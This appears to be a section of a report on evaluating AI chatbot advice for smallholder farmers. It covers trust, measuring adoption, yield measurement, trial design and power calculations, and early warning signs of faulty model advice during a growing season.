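Adding a human to an AI service seems to raise farmers' trust. The 36 Ghanaian farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* strongly agreed that knowing an extension officer had checked the AI's draft increased their trust. The paper treats this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility, which is too strong a conclusion from a few dozen people agreeing with a statement. *From agents to algorithms* (Krishna, 2026) combined a survey of 2,068 smallholders in two Indian states with 82 interviews in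 four countries. Farmers valued AI most when an extension agent or a village businesswoman acted as an intermediary. But Krishna also found officers certifying AI advice that they could not verify, which eroded trust.

An officer's approval can therefore make farmers rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Before advertising that experts check its advice, a deployer should plant known errors among the drafts, as in the reviewer checks described earlier, and count how many the officers catch.

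### A training course that raised trust

The best experimental evidence on raising farmers' trust in digital advice comes from Egypt. Abdelaziz and Abay (2025), in *Digital Literacy Training to Promote Diffusion of Digital Agricultural Tools*, randomly assigned about 2,400 farmers with smartphones to a control group or one of three kinds of training. All three taught farmers to use two apps: Mahsoly, which gives prices and helps farmers sell crops, and Cropsa, which sells inputs and advises on crop disease. One group took only the classes, the second also watched a recorded comic play about the apps, and the third took the classes and saw the play live.

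The researchers asked farmers whether they trusted sharing and receiving farm information through such apps, once before the training and again three to four months after it:

| Group | Before | After | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 76% | – |
| Classes only | 75% | 84% | 13 |
| Classes and video | 78% | 84% | 11 |
| Classes and live play | 75% | 78% | 7 |

The abstract gives the training's effects on trust as 8–13 points. Part of each effect comes from a fall in trust in the control group, which started with more trust than the others. If that high start was partly luck, some of the later fall was too, and the comparison overstates the training's effect. In the second survey alone, the trained groups were ahead of the control group by 8, 8 and 2 points. The true effects probably lie between the two sets of figures.

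The apps were the same for everyone, so trust rose without any improvement in the advice. This could be a good result if farmers had been too suspicious of the apps, or a bad one if they now accept Cropsa's mistakes more readily. The trial did not measure the quality of the advice, so its results can't show which happened. The apps' developers trained the trainers, whose pay depended on how many farmers passed a test about the apps, so the trainers had little reason to teach doubt. After the classes, 84% of farmers trusted such apps, but only 23% used one for farming at least once a month.

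None of these studies shows that trust rose most where the advice was best. A trial in 240 villages in northern Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, comes closer, since it will record trust in the advice together with fertiliser spending, yields and profits. A deployer could start by having agronomists grade 400 answers from its own logs and asking the farmers who received them how much they trust each one. If 82% of farmers with sound answers and 80% of farmers with wrong answers report high trust, then trust does not help distinguish sound answers from wrong ones.

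The Egyptian course could have included a similar test. Trainers could have shown farmers the same set of sound and faulty answers before and after the classes. If farmers had accepted 70% of the sound answers and 60% of the faulty ones before, and 85% and 45% after, the training would have improved their judgement. If both figures had risen by 15 points, it would only have made them more willing to accept advice, whether sound or faulty.

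### Choosing a measure of adoption

The ways of finding out what farmers did differ greatly in cost, and each has its own bias. The staff times here are rough estimates:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness | Staff time per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | First reaction to the answer | Comes before the farmer has acted, and few people may press it | None |
| Question in the app | Whether the farmer claims to have acted | Misses people who stopped using the service | Almost none |
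| Follow-up call | What the farmer claims to have done, and why | Memory, politeness and refusals | About an hour |
| Purchase records | What the farmer bought | Miss free practices and other shops | Little, once shops cooperate |
| Field visit | What is visible in the field | Misses past spraying and the reason for a practice | Half a day |

In-app and phone surveys can give different estimates of how many farmers follow advice. Digital Green's survey inside the app found that 60% of active users in Kenya were applying its advice, while the phone survey found 70%. The Kenyan text-message experiments found a similar gap between farmers' answers about lime and purchase records.

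The date of the call also matters, since 71% of the Kenyan users who had not applied any advice in the past month said they planned to do so later. Deployers should set the date by the type of advice, calling within a week about spraying and after planting time about seed. On the call, they should first ask what the farmer did and only then mention what the system recommended, as 60 Decibels did.

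The cheapest reliable method is probably to call many farmers and visit a few. Suppose 70% of 2,000 farmers say on the phone that they followed a recommendation. The deployer visits 150 of them at random and finds that 60% of those who said yes and 10% of those who said no had followed it. The corrected adoption rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, give or take about 7 points. The visits would take 75 working days, compared with 1,000 to visit everyone. Visits work for checking practices that leave a trace, such as row spacing or mulch. For a spray, the visitor can ask to see the empty container, which at least shows which product the farmer bought.

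### Testing over-reliance without harming anyone

To measure over-reliance properly, researchers need to see how farmers respond to wrong advice. Deliberately sending wrong advice through a live service would be indefensible, because some farmers would act on it, and even a mild error could make a family lose part of its harvest. Farmers also could not give informed consent without learning that they would be sent wrong advice on purpose.

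Hypothetical cases avoid this. An interviewer describes an invented farmer's field, plays a chatbot's answer and asks what that farmer should do. Some of the answers are wrong, and the interviewer explains the errors before leaving.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) used scenarios to test how ASHAs, India's community health workers, responded to several versions of a chatbot. Even when the right answer was fairly clear, they accepted more than half of the incorrect responses, partly because they scrutinised a chatbot less when it seemed like a familiar peer. When a version was presented as coming from the health department, they slowed down and told right answers from wrong ones better. Participants in an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), who were different people doing different tasks, performed similarly, overriding wrong advice 40% of the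 time without an explanation and 38% with one. Farmers might do better on crops they know well, or worse on unfamiliar chemicals.

Farmers' responses to hypothetical advice can overstate or understate how often they would follow it. They risk nothing by accepting advice about someone else's field, and a polite farmer may agree with whatever the interviewer plays. But a farmer who knows that some answers are wrong will look harder for mistakes than usual. To estimate the net bias, the deployer can include correct answers that it has also given to real farmers, and compare the share of farmers who accept them in the interview with the share who acted on them in the field.

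A participant may remember a wrong dose from a test case and forget the correction, so the cases should use invented product names or mistakes that would do little damage if someone copied them. The interviewer should leave the right answers in writing or as a recording, and the deployer should phone a few participants a week later to check what they remember.

Deployers can get some evidence of whether farmers follow the advice from real mistakes, without running an experiment. When reviewers find a harmful answer, the deployer has to contact the farmer anyway, and can ask during the call whether the farmer had already acted on it. The caller should give the correction first, even though this may make some farmers reluctant to admit they followed the advice.

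## Measuring the effect on the harvest

A farmer can follow sound advice without harvesting more, and a larger harvest may be due to rain rather than the advice. Some deployers measure the effect by asking farmers what difference the advice made. In the survey for *Pezego-HITL*, the great majority of the 36 Ghanaian farmers estimated that the system had helped them save most of their crop, and the paper treats this as proof of a direct benefit. But each farmer had to guess how much the pest would have destroyed without the advice.

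The World Bank credits Virtual Agronomist, an AI tool that serves more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries through WhatsApp, with "yield increases of 1.6 times". Even if this means yields 60% higher, not 160%, the gain is more than eight times the best result in this section from a randomised trial of digital advice. Some services also combine several kinds of help. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) describes Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company that runs an AI hotline, offers in-person training and sent each farmer 50 to 70 advisory texts. If its farmers earn more, the hotline may have contributed little.

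### Rain and prices

Suppose a maize grower harvests 2 tonnes per hectare in a good year and 1.2 in a poor one, and that advice adds 5% in either. If she signs up after a poor year and the next is good, her yield rises 75%, from 1.2 to 2.1 tonnes. If the order is reversed, it falls 37%, from 2 tonnes to 1.26. Farmers probably look for help more often after a bad harvest, so comparing their yields before and after they sign up will usually overstate the benefit of the advice.

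A comparison group in the same season removes this error, because both groups get the same weather. However, the result still describes only that season. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, write a farmer's profit as

π = *ε* · *y*(*a*, *s*) + *λ* − *a*

where *a* is the money invested at planting, *s* is a shock such as drought that hits everyone, *y* is the value of the harvest, and *ε* and *λ* stand for differences between farmers. An extra dollar invested earns *ε* · ∂*y*/∂*a* − 1, which depends on *s*. For example, $100 of fertiliser might add $200 of maize in good rains and $50 in a drought, so it returns 100% in one season and −50% in the other. A lottery balances *ε* and *λ* between the two groups of a trial, but a trial that lasts one season observes only one value of *s*.

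Rosenzweig and Udry followed the same farmers over several years in India and Ghana, estimated how the return on planting-stage investment varied with rainfall, and applied that relationship to long rainfall records. In both countries, an estimate from a single year had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the long-run average return. Swings in world crop prices changed returns about as much as rainfall did. The effect of advice on yield probably varies less, since returns also depend on prices and input costs. Even so, standard margins of error leave out the variation between seasons entirely.

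Running a trial for a second season is more informative than adding wetter and drier villages to a single year's trial. Using data from 75 Ghanaian villages, Rosenzweig and Udry found that comparing villages in one year did not give the same results as following the same farmers as their rainfall changed. Villages with more rain on average were also wealthier, so their farmers may have responded differently for reasons other than rainfall.

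### Why farmers blame or credit the wrong thing

Experience may not correct bad advice, even though farmers see the result of every harvest. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) reports a survey of seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. Nearly all had a view on how long the lines should be and how far apart to tie the pods, but about 85% did not know the size of their own pods and would not guess the best size.

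The researchers then varied the size and spacing of pods on the farmers' own plots. The farmers' usual spacing was close to the best, but their pod sizes were far from it. Taking part in the trial changed little, and farmers changed their pod sizes only after the researchers showed them the results from their own plots, broken down by pod size. The sample was small (232 farmers in Bali, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*), but the farmers had years of experience with a crop they harvest often.

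Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which yield is the sum of the effects of many inputs, and attending to any one of them takes some effort. A farmer who believes that pod size doesn't matter sets it more or less at random and doesn't remember what size was used, so the farmer can't learn from any harvest that the belief is wrong. The loss can be large even if attending to pod size would take little effort.

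Farmers surveyed about AI advice cannot say whether a new fertiliser dose worked if they don't track how much goes on each plot. A deployer can find such gaps cheaply by asking farmers what they did and counting how many don't know.

Weather can also mislead farmers about the quality of fertiliser. In *Misperceived Quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021) found that fertiliser from shops in the Morogoro region of Tanzania met nutrient standards, although many farmers believed that dealers sold bad fertiliser. In *Misattribution Prevents Learning*, Hoel, Michelson and colleagues argue that farmers blame the fertiliser for harvests that bad weather has spoiled, so their mistrust can persist through years of use.

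A single failed crop can mislead a farmer about the quality of fertiliser. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance that the fertiliser is bad, and believes that the crop fails nine times in ten with bad fertiliser and one time in ten with good. After a failed crop, the estimate should rise to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79%. But if the cause was a drought that would have killed the crop either way, the failure is not evidence about the fertiliser, and the estimate should have stayed at 30%.

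A farmer can abandon a chatbot's sound advice after a drought or trust its poor advice after good rains. A fall in use after a bad season is therefore weak evidence that the answers were wrong.

Farmers can judge advice more accurately by following it on half of a plot and their usual practice on the other half. Rain, soil and the farmer's skill are then nearly the same on both halves. This works well for a fertiliser dose or row spacing, but poorly for pest control, because insects move from the unsprayed half to the sprayed one.

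### Three ways to measure a yield

Yield is the harvest divided by the area, so an error in either distorts it. The staff times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | How it works | Main errors | Staff time per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer recall | An interviewer asks how many bags the farmer harvested | Memory, bags of different sizes, grain eaten or sold early | 15 minutes |
| Crop cut | Staff harvest, dry and weigh a small marked part of the field | Uneven fields, a badly placed frame, damp grain | Half a day or more |
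| Satellite | A model predicts yield from the colour of the field | Small plots, clouds, outdated boundaries | A few minutes after the boundary is mapped |

Small errors in a crop cut grow when staff scale the result up to a hectare. If a frame of 4 by 4 metres gives 3.2 kg of dry grain, the estimated yield is 2 tonnes per hectare. A weighing error of 100 grams changes this estimate by about 60 kg per hectare, or 3%, which is more than some advice services add to yields.

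Asking farmers to recall their harvest is cheaper than crop cutting, but the errors vary with plot size. *A New Spin on an Old Debate* (Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell, 2019) compared the two methods on maize plots in eastern Uganda. Farmers consistently reported larger harvests than the crop cuts showed, especially on smaller plots. As a result, small plots appeared much more productive per hectare than large ones in the farmers' reports, but not in crop cuts or satellite estimates. In Ethiopia, *Land Productivity and Plot Size* (Desiere and Jolliffe, 2018) also found that farmers overstated production on small plots, and that they understated it on larger ones.

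If everyone in a trial overstates the harvest by the same percentage, the error cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But the comparison is biased if the advice changes how farmers report. Suppose the advice raises yields by 6%, and farmers without it overstate their harvests by 20%. If app users keep better records and overstate by only 10%, their reported yield will be 1.06 × 1.10 / 1.20 = 0.97 times the other group's, so a real gain will look like a 3% loss. Gratitude to the service could instead lead users to overstate more.

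Researchers can check whether over-reporting differs between farmers with and without the advice by taking crop cuts on a random sample of plots in both groups. The sample has to be large. If the ratio of reported to measured yield varies by 50% from plot to plot, 300 crop cuts would measure the difference in over-reporting only to within about 11 percentage points, and 1,200 to within about 6. A trial designed mainly to measure yield should probably pay for crop cuts on most of its plots. The staff who take the cuts should not know which farmers had the advice.

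*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of satellites for this purpose, an evaluation of a phone service for rice farmers in Odisha, eastern India. The researchers mapped the main plots of 13,675 farmers by GPS and took 1,247 crop cuts over two seasons. They used the crop cuts to train a model that predicts yield from vegetation indices, which measure how green a field is from the light it reflects, and then predicted the yield of every plot.

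Satellite data was most useful for checking whether farmers dropping out had biased the results. About 20% did not complete the follow-up surveys, which could have distorted the comparison if, for example, farmers with poor harvests had refused. The researchers had also predicted these farmers' yields from satellite data, so they could show that this had not happened.

The satellite predictions were less dependable as a measure of the service's effect, showing a gain in the first year and none in the second. The researchers traced the discrepancy to the area used to calculate yield. Dividing farmers' reported harvests by the plot size mapped at the start gave much the same effects as the satellite, but dividing them by the area farmers said they had planted that year did not. If a farmer plants only 0.08 hectares of a 0.1-hectare plot and harvests 200 kg, the yield is 2.5 tonnes per hectare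 on the planted area but 2 tonnes on the mapped one. Evaluators therefore need to map the planted area every season.

Models that predict yields from crop greenness also tend to give values closer to the average than the actual yields, because greenness reflects only some of the factors that determine the harvest. They will probably overestimate the worst harvests, which matter most when looking for harm from the advice.

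### What randomised trials have found

No trial seems to have published the effect of a generative AI chatbot on harvests by December 2026. The closest evidence comes from digital services in which people or simpler software produce the advice:

| Trial | Advice | Comparison | Effect on yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, Odisha | Recorded calls, and agronomists' answers to farmers' questions | No service | +1.74% |
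| Rice, Nigeria | Fertiliser advice from an app, tailored to the farm | No tailored advice | +7% |
| Several crops, India and Kenya | Agronomists' advice based on photographs of the farmer's own crop | Generic messages | No significant difference |

The Odisha result is small but comes from a service that was reaching nearly 3 million farmers by the end of the trial. At the state's average yield of about 2.35 tonnes per hectare, 1.74% is roughly 41 kg of rice. Total harvests rose by more, 4.12%, so farmers with the service probably also harvested slightly more land. Cole and colleagues report that an earlier review of seven digital programmes found an average yield gain of 4%. (Precision Development, which designed the service, employs two of the four researchers, and a third is on its board.)

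The effects in Odisha depended on the weather. Farmers with the service harvested 9% more than those without it where heavy rain flooded fields in the first year, but the service made no difference where a river burst its banks early in the second season. A one-year trial in either place would have produced a misleading estimate for the state.

*One Size Fits All?*, the study of the Nigerian app, found that advice alone raised profits by 10%. The third trial casts doubt on whether tailoring is what makes advice valuable. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) covered 257 villages over three seasons. Farmers in half of them could send photographs of their crops and get a reply from an agronomist, usually within two days, while farmers in the other half got generic messages. The personal advice led to modest cuts in fertiliser and pesticide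 use but did not improve yields, crop damage, profits or incomes. Farmers who got it found it no more relevant or personal than the others found the generic messages.

The comparison shows only what personalisation added, because the other farmers got advice too. The two trials also gave different advice. The Nigerian app calculated a fertiliser dose for each farm, while many of the agronomists' messages covered general crop care. Farmers who received and read many messages did better with either kind of advice, though they may have been better farmers to begin with. Still, a deployer can't assume that tailoring by AI raises yields when tailoring by agronomists did not.

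Trials of AI-written advice have so far reported on steps before the harvest, such as farmers' engagement. In its *Paddy AI A/B test 1*, Precision Development (PxD) randomly assigned coffee farmers in India to phone messages that agronomists wrote with or without an AI assistant. According to PxD, AI can maintain farmers' engagement and possibly increase it. This finding is useful for judging cost, since AI can produce more messages, but it does not show the effect on coffee yields. Collis and colleagues write that partners in the AIEP pilots are still preparing rigorous evaluations of yields and livelihoods.

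### The Farmer.Chat trial in Kenya

The trial that will probably say most about chatbots is already under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. Abate and colleagues (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered it in October 2025 and plan to finish in March 2027. They used a computer to divide 600 villages into four equal groups:

| | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 150 villages | 150 villages |
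| Farmer.Chat | 150 villages | 150 villages |

In the Farmer.Chat villages, the team helps farmers install the app and suggests how to ask it questions. The short video features a local farmer and is meant to raise farmers' ambitions and encourage them to try new methods. Assigning whole villages makes it less likely that farmers with the app will pass its advice to the comparison group.

The main outcomes are farmers' use of extension services, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. Yields, income and food security are secondary. This order suits the sample because changes in knowledge and practice are easier to detect than changes in harvests.

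In April 2026 the researchers amended the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public record of trials. They split the 300 Farmer.Chat villages into three groups of 100. In one group, Digital Green signs up more farmers through its usual village sessions. In another, users meet to share experiences and give Digital Green feedback. The last group gets nothing extra. The sessions begin several months after the first farmers installed the app, so they may help show whether continued contact keeps people using it.

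Other trials will follow:

- AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) covers the same app in 317 villages in the Oromia region until January 2028. In one group of villages, extension agents learn to use it. In another, they also sign up farmers. Productivity is a main outcome.
- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, the trial in northern Nigeria, gives all four of its groups a chatbot, so it can show whether explaining risk improves the advice but not whether a chatbot beats having none.
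- J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a WhatsApp chatbot in Kenya for farmers and the local entrepreneurs who sell them inputs and services. The pilot ends in January 2027, and a full trial is to follow.

*Empowering Ethiopian Farmers with Data-Driven Resources*, by the research organisation AIR, reports on a Telegram chatbot that gives advice on wheat. AIR collected data from 2,470 farmers in 2026, including GPS maps of their plots, but has not reported yields. It says that extension agents often use the chatbot in group sessions, so the chatbot's logs will undercount the farmers reached.

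### The smallest gain a trial can detect

Before a trial begins, researchers calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the trial would have an 80% chance of finding. When they assign whole villages, the formula is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × *σ* × √[(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*) / (*P*(1 − *P*)*J*)]

*J* is the number of villages, *m* the number of farmers surveyed in each, *P* the share of villages that get the service, and *σ* the spread (standard deviation) of yields. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in yields that lies between villages rather than within them. The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detecting the effect.

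In a trial of 600 villages with ten farmers in each, half of the villages treated, and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the numerator of the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 and the denominator is 0.25 × 600 = 150. The minimum detectable effect is then 2.8 × √(0.19/150), or about 0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 60% of the average yield, which is plausible for small farms, the trial can detect a gain of about 6%.

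Neighbours share soil and rain, so ten farmers in one village give only as much information here as about five farmers in different places. Adding interviews in the same villages therefore helps little. The Nakuru trial plans 3,000 observations, or five farmers per village if it surveys each farmer once. By the same formula, the smallest gain it can detect is about 7.3%. Doubling the interviews in those villages would lower this by only 1.3 percentage points.

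That calculation compares all 300 villages that have the app with the 300 that do not, which assumes that the video does not change the app's effect. Comparing the 150 villages that get only the app with the 150 that get nothing avoids this assumption but raises the minimum detectable effect to about 10%.

All these figures are averages over everyone in the villages, including farmers who never open the app. If only a fifth of them use it and the others gain nothing, users have to gain five times as much to move the average by the same amount:

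| Share of farmers who use the app | Gain users need, with ten farmers per village | Gain users need, with five |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 7% |
| 60% | 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 30% | 36% |

No digital advice trial described here found a harvest gain near 30%. If only a fifth of farmers use the app, a trial needs 25 times as many villages to detect a 6% gain among users as it would if every farmer used it.

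Farmers in the comparison villages may also install Farmer.Chat, since it is available outside the trial. The average effect then depends on the difference in use between the two groups of villages. If 40% of farmers use it in the treated villages and 10% in the others, the average effect is 30% of the gain to users.

Dividing the average effect by the difference in use between the two groups of villages estimates the gain for farmers who used the app because of the trial. With an average gain of 2% and a difference in use of 20 percentage points, the estimate is 10%. The margin of error also grows fivefold, so the division does not make a weak result stronger. This method is sounder than dropping the non-users and comparing users with the farmers in the other villages, which brings back the selection bias that the lottery removed.

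Low use was less of a problem in Odisha, where the service called the farmers. In the first season, 94% of farmers with the service engaged with it, and the average farmer answered 55% of the calls. A chatbot that only responds to questions will probably reach fewer farmers.

Income is harder to measure than yield. The researchers in Ethiopia calculated that their trial could detect a change in farm revenue as small as 0.18 standard deviations, or about 21% of the average. (The formula also gives 0.18 for two groups of 106 villages with eight households each, if the intracluster correlation is 0.1.) The standard deviation of revenue is therefore about 118% of the average, almost twice the spread assumed above for yields. In Odisha, Cole and colleagues estimated that they would have needed a survey about ten times as large to measure the effect on profits precisely.

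Digital Green aims to raise participating farmers' incomes by 30% by 2028, according to The Agency Fund. If incomes in Nakuru vary as much as farm revenue in Ethiopia, the Kenyan trial could detect an average change as small as about 14%. It would then probably detect a 30% gain among users only if nearly half of the farmers used the app. A result of "no significant effect" on income would be compatible both with the app meeting its target for a smaller group and with it having no effect, so it is important to consider the whole confidence interval.

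Researchers can detect smaller effects by recording each farmer's previous yields, soil and plot size and allowing for them in the analysis. If these explain 30% of the variation in yields, the minimum detectable effect falls by about 16%, from 6% to 5%. Recruiting farmers who have already said they want the service, as in Odisha, also makes an effect easier to detect because more of them use it, but the result then applies only to such farmers.

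Adding a second season usually improves the estimate more than adding villages, because it reduces the error from weather. Suppose the true effect of advice averages 6% but varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 5 points. One season with 600 villages of ten farmers has a sampling error of 2.1 points, so the total error is √(5² + 2.1²), or 5.4 points. Doubling the villages lowers the total only to 5.2 points, while running the same trial for a second season lowers it to about 3.9. The Nakuru trial covers two seasons, which is more than most trials but still too few to represent the weather a farmer faces over a decade.

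### Losses that an average hides

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 farmers gain 5% from following a service's advice, and the other 20 lose 80% of their crop. The average gain is 0.98 × 5% − 0.02 × 80% = 3.3%. The trial would look like a success, even though each of the 20 might suffer a loss like the one in Wu's sesame field in Chuzhou.

To look for such losses, researchers should choose which harms to measure before they see any results. One obvious choice is severe crop loss, which Cole and colleagues defined as losing more than half of the rice crop. They found that the Odisha service made it less likely, by 21% in areas that had too little rain, and the same question would have shown an increase if there had been one. Researchers could also measure having to sow again, symptoms of poisoning after spraying, debts for inputs that did not work, and harvests that buyers rejected. The registered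 outcomes of the Nakuru trial include income and food security but none of these harms. The team could add a few questions about them to its last survey at little cost.

Severe losses are rare, so even a large trial measures them poorly. Suppose 10% of farmers lose more than half their crop in an ordinary season. With 600 villages, five farmers in each and the same intracluster correlation, the smallest rise a trial can detect is about 3.6 percentage points. If only a fifth of farmers use the app, the risk among users would have to rise from 10% to 28% to produce that increase, and even then the trial would miss it one time in five. A finding of "no significant increase in severe losses" would therefore not show that the app was safe.

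Pooling trials would help, as it helped Fabregas and colleagues with their text messages, as long as all the trials tested the same question. The teams in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria could agree on one definition of severe loss before any of their trials ends. For harms, a looser significance threshold than the usual 5%, such as 10%, is also sensible. This makes false alarms more likely, but a false alarm only leads to extra checking, whereas a missed harm can continue to affect farmers.

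Comparing the lowest yields in the two groups uses more of the data than a yes-or-no question. The analyst compares each group's tenth percentile, the yield that 10% of farmers fall below. If this is 400 kg per hectare without the service and 340 kg with it, the worst harvests are smaller with the service, whatever happened to the average. Satellite predictions are poorly suited to this comparison because they tend to miss very low and very high yields.

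Neither method can detect harm that a benefit elsewhere has cancelled out. If wrong advice ruins 2% of farmers and good advice saves another 2% from an outbreak, the tenth percentile and the share of severe losses may not change. Comparing subgroups can separate such effects. For example, the service may help farmers who speak Swahili and harm those who speak Gikuyu, whose questions it more often garbles. But researchers who test 20 subgroups at the 5% threshold have up to a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, so they should name three or four in advance. The smallest difference a trial can detect between two halves of the villages is also about twice the smallest overall gain it can detect, or about 12% in the example with ten farmers per village.

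Evaluators of an AI service can also trace individual losses, because the deployer has the conversations. Evaluators of human advisers could seldom do this. Suppose a survey finds 100 users who lost more than half their crop, and the researchers pick 200 other users from the same villages. Agronomists read everyone's conversations from that season without knowing who lost a crop, and mark harmful answers. If they find a harmful answer for 12% of the farmers with severe losses but only 3% of the others, the advice may have caused about nine of the 100 losses.

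Farmers whose crops are failing ask more questions, and harder ones, so the crop failure itself may cause some of that gap. The agronomists should therefore count only answers that farmers received before the damage began. An interviewer has to ask each farmer whether they followed the answer. The researchers also need the farmers' consent to link their conversations to the survey, which is much easier to get at the start of the trial than after a harvest has failed.

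## Learning before the season ends

A trial that measures harvests can show that faulty advice reduced farmers' yields, but only after they have lost the grain. To protect them, a deployer has to find the fault while the crop is still growing, using evidence that is weaker than harvest data but available sooner.

### One fault through a maize season

Suppose a deployer switches to a new language model at planting time. The old model's advice to maize farmers was to top-dress (spread more nitrogen fertiliser beside the growing plants) when the maize was knee-high. The new model's advice is to wait until the tassels appear, which is several weeks too late. Every week, 10,000 farmers ask when to top-dress.

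| How the deployer finds the fault | Week | Farmers who have had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up calls two weeks after the first answers | 2 | 20,000 |
| Satellite images of the growing crop | 8 | 80,000 |
| Weighing the harvest | 20 | 200,000 |

The last figure assumes that farmers keep asking these questions until harvest, but they would probably stop sooner. In *Optimize planting density and nitrogen fertilizer rate on green cob* (2024), Temeche, Getachew and Hailu gave irrigated maize in Ethiopia nitrogen at sowing, at knee height and just before tasselling, which came about 55 days after planting. If farmers in a district plant over four weeks, fertilising ends after about twelve weeks, and 120,000 farmers get the wrong answer instead of 200,000.

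Suppose half the farmers who receive the faulty advice follow it, and each loses 100 kg of maize. If the deployer finds the fault only at harvest, the farmers lose 6,000 tonnes in total. If it finds the fault in week eight, they lose at most 4,000 tonnes, and in week two at most 1,000. The week-two loss could be close to zero, because most of the farmers told to delay nitrogen would still have time to apply it at the right moment. Advice to apply all the nitrogen at sowing would be much harder to correct, because rain may wash it out of the soil.

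The caller in week two has to ask farmers what they plan to do as well as what they have done. A farmer who is waiting for the tassels has done nothing wrong yet, so a survey of past actions would miss the fault in the advice. Satellite images in week eight may show paler fields, but drought and weeds also make maize pale. The deployer can attribute the paleness to the advice only by comparing these fields with similar ones whose owners got the old answer.

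### Predicting the harvest from early signs

An early indicator, which statisticians call a surrogate, is something measurable during the season that predicts the harvest, such as the date of top-dressing or leaf colour. Gracia-Romero, Kefauver and colleagues studied maize in Zimbabwe in *Leaf versus whole-canopy remote sensing methodologies for crop monitoring under conservation agriculture* (2020). They found that chlorophyll readings, which measure how green a leaf is, were the best of their leaf measurements for judging its nitrogen content.

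Several indicators may point in different directions. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues describe a way to combine them into one prediction. It needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment, which shows who got the new advice and what the early indicators were, but not yet the yields. The second comes from earlier seasons and includes both the indicators and the yields, but nobody in it needs to have had the new advice. The deployer then takes three steps:

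1. Use the earlier seasons to work out what yield to expect from each combination of indicators, allowing for things that the advice can't change, such as soil and plot size. This expected yield is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for every farmer in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of farmers with the old advice from the average index of farmers with the new advice.

If *Y* is the yield, *S* the indicators and *X* the fixed characteristics, the index is E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average yield of farms with those values. When yield rises in a straight line with each indicator, the calculation is simpler:

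effect on yield = (effect on indicator 1 × its weight) + (effect on indicator 2 × its weight) + …

The weights come from the earlier seasons. Suppose each week's delay in top-dressing was associated with 100 kg less maize per hectare, and each extra point of leaf greenness with 40 kg more. The faulty model delays top-dressing by an average of 1.5 weeks and lowers greenness by 2 points. The predicted effect is −(1.5 × 100) − (2 × 40) = −230 kg per hectare, and this estimate is available weeks before harvest.

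The prediction is right only if three conditions hold. First, the deployer must have assigned the advice at random or adjusted for every relevant difference between the groups. Second, the advice must affect yield only through the indicators, so that knowing which advice a farmer got would not improve a yield prediction based on them. Third, the link between indicators and yield must be the same in the experiment as in the earlier seasons. The deployer can't test the second condition before the harvest, because no farmer's record yet contains both the new advice and a yield.

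Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. They used the Riverside site as the experiment and three other sites as the earlier data. Over the nine years, the programme raised employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. Extrapolating directly from the first six quarters (18 months) would have overestimated this at 11.7 points, because the effect faded. The surrogate index estimated 6.1 points from the same six quarters, but only 1.1 from one quarter, so it needed more than one quarter of data to be accurate.

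Farming is a harder case than the California study because early indicators such as leaf colour in week eight are not part of the harvest. In California, the main outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so it included the early indicators.

Errors in the indicators also carry over into the prediction. In PxD's *Kenya Agricultural Lime Messaging Trial 2017*, one of the trials of text messages about lime, 13.0% of farmers who got texts bought lime according to purchase records, against 10% of the others. In phone surveys, the shares were 15.2% and 11%. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the surveys and 3 in the records. A deployer that multiplied the survey figure by the expected gain from lime would overstate the benefit by about a third.

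### When a greener field yields less

The second condition can fail with nitrogen fertiliser. Most smallholders apply too little, so in their past data greener fields yield more. If a model update recommends far too much, fields turn greener and the index predicts a gain. But too much nitrogen can also make plants tall and weak. Plants that bend or break (lodging) may yield less and are harder to harvest.

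In the Ethiopian trial, Temeche and colleagues got the highest grain yield, 8.3 tonnes per hectare, with 92 kg of nitrogen. With 184 kg, the yield fell to 7.5 tonnes, not significantly more than with no nitrogen, and they estimated by eye that up to 20% of the plants had lodged (fallen over).

An index based on greenness would probably not detect the excess nitrogen. In *Synergistic Modulation of Nitrogen and Chemical Regulation* (2026), Liu, Meng and colleagues grew densely planted maize in north-eastern China with up to 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Leaf greenness and leaf area were about the same at 360 kg as at 240 kg, but at 360 kg the stems were weaker, more plants lodged and there was no extra grain. According to *Rice Growth Estimation and Yield Prediction*, the most common greenness index stops rising once maize has more than about two square metres of leaf per square metre of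 ground, so above that level satellites using the index cannot distinguish a well-fertilised field from an over-fertilised one.

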